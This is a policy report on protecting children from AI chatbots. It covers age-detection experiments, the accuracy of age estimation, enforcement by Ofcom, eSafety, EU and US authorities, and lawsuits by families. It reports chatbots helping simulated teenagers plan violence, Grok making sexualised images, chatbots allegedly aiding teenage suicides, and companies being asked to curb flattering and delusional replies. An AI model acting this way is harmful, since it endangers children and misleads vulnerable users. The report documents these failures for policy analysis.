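Academic researchers asked whether a chatbot does anything when a child reveals her age. Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, ran 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity. In a typical one they did the following:

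1. They opened a new private browser session and typed a message such as "i am 9 years old".
2. They asked the chatbot how old it thought the user was.
3. They asked for a short poem about dogs, to see whether the chatbot would carry on.

When the user had stated an age or school year, the chatbots recognised a child under 13 in 93% of the short conversations and 99% of the long ones. They never blocked the user, although all five companies' policies barred under-13s, except that Google allowed them on supervised accounts. In one conversation ChatGPT correctly calculated that a user born in 2020 was 5, then insisted that the user was 16.

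### How test accounts can mislead

Figueira and colleagues didn't log in, because they would have needed a separate account for every experiment. Their results therefore don't show whether OpenAI's age prediction, which works on accounts, would have detected the same children. A child could also avoid age prediction by using the chatbot without logging in, as the researchers did.

Tests with accounts have the opposite problem. A tester who gives an age of 13 should get the teenage version of ChatGPT, so the test doesn't show what happens when children lie about their age. A tester who claims to be 25 and asks 20 questions may get adult replies, even if the system would have identified a real child after a few weeks of normal use.

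Companies' minimum ages also complicate comparisons. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults, so a 13-year-old could not have registered honestly. Character.AI was due to end open-ended chat for under-18s on 25 November, in the middle of the CCDH and CNN test, so some of the results published in March 2026 may describe a product that children could no longer officially use by then.

Failure rates also don't measure the chance that a child will come to harm, because testers choose prompts that are likely to expose a weakness, and most children never send them. In the Australian survey, 3% of the children who had used an AI assistant or companion said that it had suggested they could do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. That is compatible with a 50% failure rate on dangerous questions if few children ask them, although the children who do ask are the ones who most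 need a good answer.

### The test that nobody has run

Nobody appears to have published a test that sent identical prompts from children's accounts in several countries. Such a test would be the most direct way to find out whether the laws are making chatbots behave more differently from country to country or more alike.

The CCDH and CNN test comes closest to comparing chatbots' behaviour across countries. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that 76% of responses to the American accounts were helpful. If the overall rate was 75% and each country supplied half the responses, the Irish rate must have been about 74%. The similar rates are weak evidence of a uniform product, because the prompts apparently weren't identical: nine scenarios were set in the United States and nine in Ireland (The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help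 teens plan violence*). There was also little reason to expect a difference, since neither place had a specific rule on chatbots helping children plan attacks.

A proper comparison would need a large sample. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates of bad replies in two countries. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

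replies from each country. If the rates are 10% and 15%, n is about 680. CCDH and CNN had only 36 replies per chatbot per country, which is enough to detect a gap of roughly 30 percentage points but not much less. Replies to the same prompt also tend to resemble one another, so 680 replies to 100 different prompts would be much more informative than 680 replies to five.

The accounts should match in everything except location. Researchers would create them on the same day, with the same stated age, language and type of phone. Each should have a local internet connection and app-store account, since a company may recognise a VPN. Researchers would send the prompts at the same time everywhere, because companies update their models often. The people scoring the replies shouldn't know which country each came from.

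The test would also need adult accounts in every country. If a chatbot refused to play a girlfriend for a 15-year-old in Sydney but not for one in Toronto, the adult accounts would show whether the company has a special rule for Australian children or refuses everyone in Australia.

Some prompts should test conduct that the laws treat differently, such as a chatbot claiming to be a child's friend, giving opinions or recalling personal details from the previous day. Others should test for encouragement of suicide, which nearly all the laws address. If replies differed between countries only for the first group, the laws would be a likely cause.

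### How often age checks make mistakes

The best independent figures on facial age estimation come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2014 the most accurate software NIST tested was wrong by an average of 4.3 years. Although the two tests aren't strictly comparable, by October 2024 software from the British company Yoti had the lowest average error for 13- to 16-year-olds, at 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. That is good for an estimate from a photograph, but not accurate enough to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old reliably. Yoti's software also gave false positives for about 8% of children aged 8 to 12.

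Age-check companies can reduce the risk with a safety margin. Under the Challenge 25 rule, anyone who looks younger than 25 must prove by other means that they are over 18. A false positive here is a minor whom the software judges to be at least 25. In NIST's first round of results, in May 2024, the false positive rate on good-quality photographs ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% (Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*). Two years later, the best result was 1.7% (Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*).

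This improvement in safety makes access harder for young adults. A 20-year-old who looks 20 fails Challenge 25 even if the software is perfectly accurate, and has to show a document or accept the children's version.

Accuracy also varies between groups. NIST breaks down its results by age, sex, race and broad region of birth, though region is only a rough proxy for skin tone. In the May 2026 update, one company's software had low average errors for East Asian, South East Asian and Eastern European men, while its average error for East African men and women had only just fallen below 3.5 years. A company that uses the same cut-off worldwide may therefore send more adults to document checks in Kenya than in Poland.

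Age prediction has no comparable public evaluation, and chatbot companies don't publish their error rates. The nearest evidence again comes from Figueira and colleagues, who also gave the chatbots hints, such as homework questions and favourite television shows, without stating an age. The chatbots recognised a child 19% of the time after one hint and 42% after six. They recognised 11-year-olds only 7% of the time after six hints.

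They did much better with older users, placing 87% of supposed teenagers and 99% of supposed adults in the right group in longer conversations. But the prompts were about things like exam revision and salary negotiations, and real people are less typical of their age. OpenAI's system also uses account information, so its accuracy could be considerably higher or lower.

Australia's under-16 social media law gives some idea of how age checks perform at scale. According to eSafety's briefing notes, early research found that the share of under-16s with accounts fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. That is a drop of only just over a third, even though platforms had reported removing or restricting 4.7 million accounts.

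eSafety also found that some platforms let children retry the same age check repeatedly. Suppose a facial check wrongly passes a 15-year-old 10% of the time. If each attempt were independent, five attempts would give her a 41% chance of getting through. In practice the same face tends to produce similar estimates, so the true figure would be lower, but she could also change the lighting or borrow an older sister.

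### A worked example

Even an accurate age check makes many mistakes when a company applies it to millions of people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are minors, and its age prediction correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would find 9 million minors and miss 1 million. It would also restrict 4.5 million adults, a third of everyone it flags.

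The table compares this case with two others. All the figures are invented.

| | Basic case | Stricter setting | Fewer minors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minors among 100 million users | 10 million | 10 million | 2 million |
| Minors caught | 90% | 97% | 90% |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Minors missed | 1 million | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Adults restricted | 4.5 million | 13.5 million | 4.9 million |
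| Adults as a share of those flagged | 33% | 58% | 73% |

The stricter setting catches another 700,000 minors but restricts another 9 million adults, or about 13 adults for each extra minor. The check is as accurate in the last column as in the first, but most of the people it flags there are adults because the service has few minors. A company whose users are nearly all adults will therefore probably get more complaints about the same technology.

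### Whether the protection is worth the cost

How much these mistakes matter depends on what a flagged user loses. An adult placed in the teenage version of ChatGPT can still write a report or plan a holiday. If a law required the company to exclude suspected minors, the same error would lock 4.5 million adults out of the product. Age prediction is therefore much easier to defend when it moves users to a milder version than when it excludes them.

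All 100 million users lose some privacy, because the company has to analyse their behaviour, including what they talk about, to find the 10 million minors. If half of the wrongly flagged adults appeal, 2.25 million people must also submit a selfie or an identity document. Some will prefer not to, perhaps because they have talked to the chatbot about their health or marriage and don't want those conversations connected to a passport.

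Lueks and colleagues point out that an age-check service in Europe may need parental consent to process a child's personal data, but its operator doesn't know whether a user is a child until the check is done. They also note that German law requires online services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where feasible and reasonable, which may conflict with making everyone open an account to prove their age.

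A deeper objection is that age checks keep children away from badly designed products instead of making the products safer. *Children Are Not the Enemy* (Ramokapane, Huan and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should design any service that children are likely to use with children in mind. It warns that restrictions can push children into less visible parts of the internet and cut them off from support. Its example is Mats Steen, a Norwegian with a severe muscle disease who found friendship and a community in the game World of Warcraft.

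The example is less persuasive for companion chatbots, because Steen's friends were real people. A shy teenager may still learn something from practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot, but the chatbot doesn't have to act as her girlfriend for that. Ramokapane and colleagues also accept that some services should be for adults only. Strict checks therefore seem reasonable for an app that mainly offers sexual role-play. Children lose little of value if they can't use it, and adults can decide whether it is worth a document check. Such checks are much harder to justify for a general-purpose chatbot that children use for homework.

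Companies shouldn't rely on age checks for the most serious dangers. The million minors whom the check misses in the basic case get the adult version. If that version handles talk of suicide badly, age prediction won't help them. Safer replies for everyone would protect both these minors and suicidal adults.

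## Enforcement in the United Kingdom and Australia

Britain's Ofcom and Australia's eSafety enforce dedicated online safety laws, and both can fine companies based abroad. Most of their cases so far concern pornography sites and social networks, and only a few involve AI. The non-AI cases are still useful because the operator of a small overseas companion app has much the same choices as the operator of a small pornography site when a regulator writes to them.

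### Ofcom's age-check cases

An Ofcom case usually goes through these steps:

1. Ofcom opens an investigation and may send an information notice, which the company must answer by law.
2. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke the law, it sends a provisional decision and gives the company time to respond.
3. In its final decision Ofcom can impose a fine, order changes and add a daily penalty until the company makes them.
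4. If a serious breach continues, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment and advertising companies stop serving the site, or to make internet providers block it.

SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025) reports that Ofcom had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps by October 2025. A year later Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth just over £7 million in total, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. Fines outnumber providers because Ofcom fines a company separately for lacking age checks and for ignoring an information notice.

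The table shows eight of the age-check cases.

| Provider | Time from opening to fine | Total fines | What the service did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Itai Tech (AI "nudify" site) | About 6 months | £55,000 | Blocked British users before the fine |
| AVS Group (18 sites) | 4 months | £1.08 million | Added age checks after the fine |
| Kick Online Entertainment | Over 6 months | £800,000 | Added age checks before the fine |
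| 8579 LLC | Nearly 7 months | £1.4 million | Still lacked age checks when fined |
| Youngtek Solutions (four sites) | Over 8 months | £600,000 | Added age checks before the fine |
| Xgroovy | Nearly 12 months | £730,000 | Added age checks, then blocked British users, before the fine |
| Porntrex | 12 months | £285,000 | Not reported |
| Cyberitic | Over 14 months | About £70,000 | Not reported |

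The last two fines date from 27 November 2026, according to the entry *Office of Communications opened an investigation into Cyberitic LLC* in Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

By the time Ofcom announced its £730,000 fine against the porn site Xgroovy in September 2026, the site had already added age checks and then blocked British users altogether. Ofcom (2026) found it in breach only from July to November 2025. The announcement's headline, "Porn site deploys age checks as Ofcom fines it", misleadingly suggests that the fine produced the checks.

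Youngtek changed even sooner. Ofcom opened its investigation on 10 September 2025, and the breach ended on 22 September, according to Ofcom (2026). The fine came eight months later. Youngtek may have been planning to add checks anyway, but the 12-day gap suggests that the investigation made it act sooner.

AVS is the clearest example of a company that changed after a fine. It had relied partly on an age check that accepted uploaded photographs, so a child could have used a picture of an adult. In December 2025 Ofcom fined it £1 million for inadequate checks and £50,000 for ignoring an information notice, and threatened a further £1,000 a day from 6 December. Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance* (2025) records a total daily penalty of £8,000 for the missing checks, so AVS apparently fixed all 18 sites within about eight days. In March 2026 it still had not paid the £1.05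 million.

Ofcom also closes cases without a fine. It dropped its investigation of Trendio, which ran 11 pornography sites, because the company had taken steps in good faith before the deadline. The file-sharing services 1Fichier and Gofile began using software that recognises known images of child abuse, and Ofcom took no further action against them, according to Bristows' *Ofcom publishes update on 11 investigations under the Online Safety Act*.

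### Why most of the fines are unpaid

Only two of the 11 providers had paid by October 2026, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Griffiths doesn't name the two, but they are probably Itai Tech and the pornography company First Time Videos, because Itai Tech's £55,000 and the £80,000 that Ofcom imposed on First Time Videos in June 2026 add up to exactly that sum.

If a company has property in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send in bailiffs. If it doesn't, Ofcom has to find people or assets abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise the British judgment. According to Griffiths, some companies have deliberately registered in places that require them to disclose little about themselves. Howse (2026) reports in *Porn sites get UK age-check compliance warning as watchdog details recent fine* that Ofcom could not identify the provider of the pornography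 site Fapello but fined it £630,000.

Other companies refuse openly. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in 2025. In 2026, 4chan's lawyer said it faced a further fine of £520,000 and would not pay, according to *Porn site fined £800,000 for not rolling out age checks*.

A court can't block a site just because its owner hasn't paid a fine. Once the site complies with the Act or blocks British users, Ofcom loses its grounds for a court order and can only pursue the debt. This may explain why AVS added age checks but didn't pay its fine.

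Suppose, using invented figures, that age checks would cost a foreign site £200,000 a year in lost business, and that without them it expects a £600,000 fine. If it sees a 20% chance that Ofcom will collect the money, the expected cost of the fine is £120,000, and ignoring the law is cheaper than complying. If it also sees a 30% chance that a court will cut off its British income of £500,000, the expected cost rises by £150,000 to £270,000, and complying becomes cheaper. The threat of a block can therefore work where a fine doesn't, but only if companies believe that Ofcom will use it. Ofcom does not appear to have obtained such an order yet.

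Ofcom's most serious enforcement attempt concerned a suicide forum that reports have linked to more than 130 deaths in Britain. The forum blocked British users, but Ofcom found the block ineffective or not consistently maintained. Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 and prepared to ask a court for further measures, according to Antoniou, a law lecturer at the University of Essex. In July 2026 Ofcom dropped its plan to seek a court order because the forum's own block was by then keeping out most British users. Ofcom said this was the most the Online Safety Act could achieve.

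Griffiths suggests changing the law so that courts could block a site for not paying a fine, or stop a site from returning after it has withdrawn from Britain. A single order could also cover copies of a site that appear later under other addresses. These changes would matter for companion chatbots too, since a small developer can reopen an app under a new name.

### Fines compared with the legal maximum

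Ofcom's largest known fine under the Act is £1.35 million, imposed on 8579 LLC for lacking age checks. That is 7.5% of the £18 million maximum for a company with worldwide revenue below £180 million. All 31 fines together come to well under half of that maximum.

This doesn't prove that Ofcom is lenient, because it takes a company's size and turnover into account, and an £18 million fine might be several times what a small site earns in a year. For the largest companies the limit is 10% of worldwide revenue, but none of the known fines under the Act was against a company of that size, so there is no evidence yet of how severe Ofcom would be with OpenAI or Google.

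### Ofcom's AI cases

Ofcom has investigated at least four providers over AI products:

| Provider | Product | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Itai Tech | Undress.cc, which edits photographs to make people look naked | Fined £55,000; blocked British users |
| Duplanto | Pornhaven.ai, an adult site | Blocked British users; case closed |
| Novi | Companion chatbot | Investigation opened; no decision reported |
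| X | Social network that includes Grok | Investigation open |

Itai Tech is the only AI company known to have been fined, and its £55,000 fine is less than 1% of the total. Ofcom reduced the fine because the company had blocked British users soon after the investigation opened. The company was fined for lacking age checks, not for undressing people in photographs. Under that rule, the site could have stayed open to British adults if it had checked their ages.

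The X case is much larger. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 about sexualised images that Grok had made, and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 3 February it concluded that the Act didn't allow it to investigate xAI as part of the case. Later that month, according to Digital Policy Alert, it announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts and devices Ofcom controlled.

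In October Ofcom narrowed the investigation. It had found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes reach pornography on X, a problem largely unrelated to the reports about Grok. X fixed it immediately. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator then stopped investigating whether X had broken its duties to protect children from harmful content, without reaching a decision.

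The case was still open in early December, nearly 11 months after it began, and Ofcom had not announced a provisional decision. It now concerns illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material, so it still covers the most serious allegations about Grok and children.

### How large companies respond to Ofcom

Large companies negotiate or go to court, while many small ones ignore Ofcom's letters. In May 2026 X agreed to review British users' reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content more quickly, and to block access in Britain to accounts run by banned terrorist organisations. Ofcom (2026) said these commitments, if X met them, would give British users some of the strongest protections on X anywhere. X met the agreed targets in its first quarterly report, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal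 hate content* (2026), but Ofcom remained concerned about how well it removed such material.

X changed its practice without being fined, and its commitments cover only Britain. Human reviewers can easily deal with British reports first, so the economic theory predicts that this kind of safeguard will stay local.

Meta, X and TikTok also challenged Ofcom's demands for data about how they moderate content. They lost because they failed to show that the demands were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. Griffiths expects large companies to be more likely to pay fines too, since most have assets in Britain that Ofcom could seize.

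### Australia's eSafety

eSafety relies more on warnings and negotiation. The table shows its main cases involving technology companies.

| Company | What eSafety did | What the company did | Where the change applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider of AI nudify services | Formal warning, September 2025 | Withdrew by November 2025 | Australia |
| Hugging Face | Raised concerns about misuse of AI models | Changed its terms of use | Worldwide |
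| Four companion-app companies | Transparency notices, October 2025 | Withdrew, restricted access or added safeguards | Mixed |
| Roblox | Negotiated promises in 2025; enforceable undertaking in August 2026 | Added age checks for chat | Australia and two other countries first, then worldwide |
| Telegram | Fine of A$957,780, February 2025 | Said it would appeal | None reported |
| X | Fine of A$610,500, October 2023 | Fought it in court | None reported |

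The nudify services had been getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, and pupils had used them to make sexual images of their classmates. The UK-based provider withdrew from Australia within about two months of a warning from eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, without being fined. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, changed its terms for all users, requiring them to reduce the risk that people will use their models to make child abuse material. Leaving Australia would not have solved its problem, because anyone who downloads a model can build a service with it elsewhere.

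eSafety has also pursued a person who used AI. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting sexual deepfakes of Australian women. This was a larger penalty than Ofcom's fine on Itai Tech, which ran a service for making such images.

Roblox is a gaming platform popular with children. In September 2025, after talks with eSafety, it promised to make the accounts of Australian under-16s private by default and to stop adults from contacting them without a parent's consent. That December it began requiring age checks for chat in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands, and in January 2026 it extended them to the rest of the world.

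Roblox tried a safeguard in a few countries and then applied it everywhere, which looks more like a Brussels effect than anything in Ofcom's record. However, American families and several US states were suing Roblox over child safety at the time, so eSafety probably influenced where the checks started more than whether they spread. In August 2026 Roblox gave eSafety an enforceable undertaking, a formal promise that a court can enforce. eSafety had depended largely on the company's goodwill to keep its 2025 promises.

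The fines on X and Telegram concerned their answers to eSafety's questions, not harm to a particular child. X argued that it didn't have to answer because eSafety had addressed the questions to Twitter Inc., which had since merged into X Corp. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025, almost two and a half years after eSafety asked the questions. A chatbot company could cause a similar delay, and its model would have changed several times before the court ruled.

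Telegram's fine for answering late is less than 2% of the A$49.5 million maximum for breaching Australia's codes, but that maximum doesn't apply to late answers. Australia's new duty of care will raise the maximum to 5% of global revenue, which would make the gap much wider for a large company.

### When services change, and where

Most large pornography sites added age checks before Ofcom had fined anyone for lacking them. The ten most visited sites all had checks for British users by September 2025, according to Ofcom. GMX's *Ofcom's online porn crackdown escalates* (2026) reports that 77 of the top 100 had them by January 2026. Ofcom had announced only two age-check fines by then, on Itai Tech and AVS.

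These sites show the law's deterrent effect better than the list of fines does. The list covers companies that missed the deadline, so it omits nearly all those that the law persuaded to comply in time. Of the companies on the list, Youngtek, Kick, Xgroovy and Itai Tech acted after Ofcom opened an investigation but before it fined them, while AVS acted only after its fine. The investigations, and the threat of penalties to follow, seem to have changed companies' behaviour more than the fines themselves did.

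The changes mostly applied only in Britain. Ofcom noted early in its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025) that a small number of services had blocked Britain instead of checking ages. It reported the same of Fapello in July 2026. Ofcom accepts such a block if it works, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected regulators to do. This makes it cheaper for a company to treat Britain differently.

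File-sharing is probably an exception. A service that scans uploads for known abuse images can't tell in advance which country's users will open a file, so scanning only for British users makes little sense. Much the same is true of models hosted on Hugging Face.

Neither regulator has yet forced a large chatbot company to change how its model responds to teenagers, so their records can't show whether such changes would spread worldwide, as the economic theory predicts.

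### Criticism of the regulators

The British complaint about delay started before the Grok scandal. Crowther's *Ofcom launches formal investigation* reports that more than 30 MPs and peers asked Ofcom in November 2025 to investigate X urgently. When the investigation opened in January, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said victims would not accept any delay, according to Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*.

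Ofcom replies that the Act obliges it to gather evidence and hear the company's response before it decides, and that narrowing the X case will help it proceed in a "timely and efficient way". This is reasonable for a complicated investigation of a large social network, but less convincing for Xgroovy. Ofcom took almost a year to fine that site for lacking an age check, even though anyone could have confirmed the lack by visiting the site.

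Campaigners also say that Ofcom is too lenient. *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that they condemned its decision to stop pursuing the suicide forum. Ofcom replied that it had no legal basis for a court order, but would monitor the site and press the government for stronger powers. Since the law does require a continuing breach, this criticism applies mainly to Parliament.

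Ofcom has less excuse for its secrecy about payment. *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) pointed out in March that Ofcom published its fines but declined to say whether companies had paid them. *Porn platforms’ UK age-check fines spotlight questions over Ofcom’s transparency* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Ofcom cited process rules when campaigners asked for more information. Yet Ofcom had already recorded AVS's non-payment on its website, and it gave the overall figures in October after the Lords committee asked. Publishing them regularly would let other countries judge whether Britain's approach is worth copying.

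The opposite criticism is that the regulators restrict lawful speech. Elon Musk, who owns X, made this objection to the Grok investigation, and 4chan has sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that British law can't govern what Americans publish in the United States. Ofcom replies that the Act protects only people in Britain, and that a company can meet its duties by blocking British users, which doesn't affect what Americans may read.

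British adults can still lose access to lawful material. In February 2026, Pornhub closed its site to new British users instead of complying with the age-check rules, according to The Christian Institute's *Ofcom fines porn company £1.35m over ‘child protection’ failures*. Ofcom (2026) began investigating Pornhub's owner, Aylo, that September.

In Australia the criticism has succeeded before judges and a tribunal. In 2024 eSafety ordered X to remove a post by the Canadian activist Chris Elston that insulted a transgender man. The tribunal overturned the order in July 2025 because it wasn't satisfied that Elston had intended to cause serious harm.

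The other defeat matters more for products that operate worldwide. In April 2024 eSafety ordered X to remove videos of the stabbing of a bishop in Sydney. X hid them from users in Australia, but eSafety asked the Federal Court to make X hide them worldwide, arguing that Australians could use a VPN to get round a local block. The judge refused to extend a temporary order requiring this, partly because it would have decided what people in other countries could see, and eSafety dropped the case in June.

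## Enforcement in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere

Few countries have a dedicated online safety regulator like Ofcom or eSafety. In the EU and the United States, the first authorities to act against chatbots used privacy and consumer law, and families have sued under the much older law of negligence and defective products.

### Italy blocks Replika and ChatGPT

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the companion app Replika to suspend its service in the country, citing risks to children, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Replika's American owner, Luka, said it excluded minors. But EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the EU's board of privacy regulators, notes that the app had no age check at the time.

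Luka then added an age check, but according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million*, users could change their birth date after registering without any verification. The fine came in 2025, more than two years after the first order.

The order may have had a larger effect outside Italy. Within days, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika for users everywhere, and in March it restored the feature for people who had joined before February. Luka's chief executive said Replika had never been meant for erotic conversation, so she may have wanted the change anyway. The order covered only Italy, so Luka didn't need to remove the feature elsewhere to satisfy the Garante. It may have feared that other regulators would follow, and since it couldn't tell children from adults, it had no way to restrict only the children.

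The Garante turned to ChatGPT the next month. Garante (2024) traces the case to press reports of a bug on 20 March 2023. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante, 2023), the authority agreed to reconsider the block if OpenAI took several measures. Italian users would have to state their age before using ChatGPT again, and OpenAI would have to plan a stronger age check. The service returned on 28 April.

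OpenAI's changes that month varied in their reach:

| Change | Where it applied |
| --- | --- |
| Users had to confirm or state their age | Italy |
| A form for objecting to the use of personal data in training | EU |
| A setting to turn off chat history and keep chats out of training | Worldwide |

OpenAI said the worldwide setting hadn't resulted from the Italian ban. The age question is harder to reconcile with the economic theory, because it costs almost nothing and so should have spread to other countries. It may not have spread because American privacy law requires parental consent to collect data from children a company knows are under 13, and OpenAI would have learned which users were under 13 by asking everyone's age. Italy still has its own version of OpenAI's age checks.

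The Garante's final decision, published in December 2024, fined OpenAI €15 million for several privacy violations, including the lack of age verification. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign, according to Chiara (2025). AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the period concerned, which implies revenue of a little over €750,000.

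OpenAI met the Garante's conditions within a month, although it could easily have given up a market as small as Italy. It most likely complied because privacy regulators across the EU enforce the same law. They had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT in April 2023, so OpenAI risked losing much more than the Italian market.

A Rome court suspended the Garante's fine against OpenAI in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it a year later, after a hearing on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, cited in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, explain that the court decided the case on jurisdiction alone and never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law. By the time of the Garante's decision, OpenAI had opened an Irish office, which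 made Ireland's regulator its lead authority in the EU. The annulment also removed the order to run an information campaign, according to Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026).

The ruling makes it harder for a national regulator to act alone against OpenAI, as Italy's did in 2023. A company with no office in the EU has no lead authority, so any member state's regulator can still act against it. Small American companion apps are therefore more exposed than OpenAI to a sudden block, though they usually have less to lose in each country.

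### The European Commission and Grok

The European Commission has no chatbot case specifically about children, but its case on Grok comes close. On 26 January 2026 it opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its network in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission can therefore find a breach if X's assessment was inadequate, without proving that each image at issue was illegal.

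X announced its restrictions on Grok's images 12 days before the case began, so the case can't have caused them, although the threat of one may have.

The Commission can impose temporary measures or accept binding promises from X. According to IT-Online, opening the case removed national regulators' power to enforce the Act over the same suspected breaches. If the Commission is slow, they cannot use the Act to step in. The Commission appears not to have reached a decision on Grok by early December 2026. Its previous case against X took two years and ended in December 2025 with a €120 million fine over advertising transparency, researchers' access to data and interface design, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*.

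The Commission's other cases about minors concern social media and pornography sites. Its investigation of TikTok's age assurance and protection of minors was still open in February 2026, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Since August the Commission has been able to bring a case against ChatGPT as a very large service.

### American regulators

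The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began by sending letters to Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI in September 2025, asking about potential harm to children who use chatbots as companions (Ortutay, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*). The FTC used its power to study an industry, so the companies had to answer but faced no penalty for what their answers revealed about their products.

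The agency's 2026 investigation could have more serious consequences. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, and Axios reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies in general, not only about children. Anthropic said the investigation could lead it to change how it designs its models. Such changes would be more likely to reach users worldwide than a new age check.

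State attorneys general have been more active on child safety. Each is a state's chief legal officer and can sue companies under its consumer and privacy laws. Their main actions on chatbots were:

- December 2024: Texas opened investigations of Character.AI and 14 other companies under its children's privacy law and its general one (Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations*).
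- August 2025: 44 attorneys general warned Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others that they would use all their powers to protect children (eWeek's *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids' AI Chatbot Exposure*).
- December 2025: a similar group asked more than a dozen companies for better safeguards against flattery and delusional replies. It wanted commitments by 16 January, according to the Connecticut Attorney General.
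- January 2026: Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders, in the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026)).
- October 2026: eight states sued OpenAI.

Kentucky sued Character.AI partly under the state's general privacy law, alleging that the company had no age gates, parental consent or identity checks. The state seeks damages and a court order changing the company's practices (Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI*). Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for under-18s before Kentucky sued. By May, other companies had begun changing their policies to prepare for investigations (Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026)).

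The states that sued OpenAI coordinated closely. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states shared lawyers and that their complaints contained large identical passages, many echoing claims that Meta had settled with states in August. That settlement concerned teenagers' use of social media, so it is a model for a chatbot settlement rather than an example of one.

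Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separately, so eight courts could order eight different sets of changes. OpenAI would have a strong reason to settle with all eight states on the same terms, and then offer those terms to the other 42 before they sued too.

### Families' lawsuits

Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. Three more families sued in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

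The most important ruling came in Garcia's case in May 2025, when the Florida judge let her argue that the Character.AI app was a defective product. American law generally makes it easier to win damages for a badly designed product than for harmful words, which free-speech law protects. If the app's design is the defect, the company should fix the design, because removing individual messages won't reduce its liability much.

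JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with the families in Colorado, New York and Texas. No jury therefore ruled on the argument, and because the companies didn't disclose the terms, nobody outside the cases knows whether they promised to change their products.

The cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. Adam Raine's parents asked for damages and for changes to ChatGPT, including age verification and a refusal to answer questions about methods of self-harm. By December 2026 their suit was no longer unusual. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits, including one from a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son died. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit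 Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother also sued in California over her daughter's suicide.

These two cases suggest that American lawsuits may also give companies a strong reason to protect teenagers abroad. If California's courts accept such claims, a death in Beirut could cost OpenAI as much as one in Los Angeles. The company could then reduce its legal risk much more by protecting teenagers everywhere than by protecting only those in the United States. But a court might decide that a foreign family should sue in its own country.

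### Character.AI's bankruptcy

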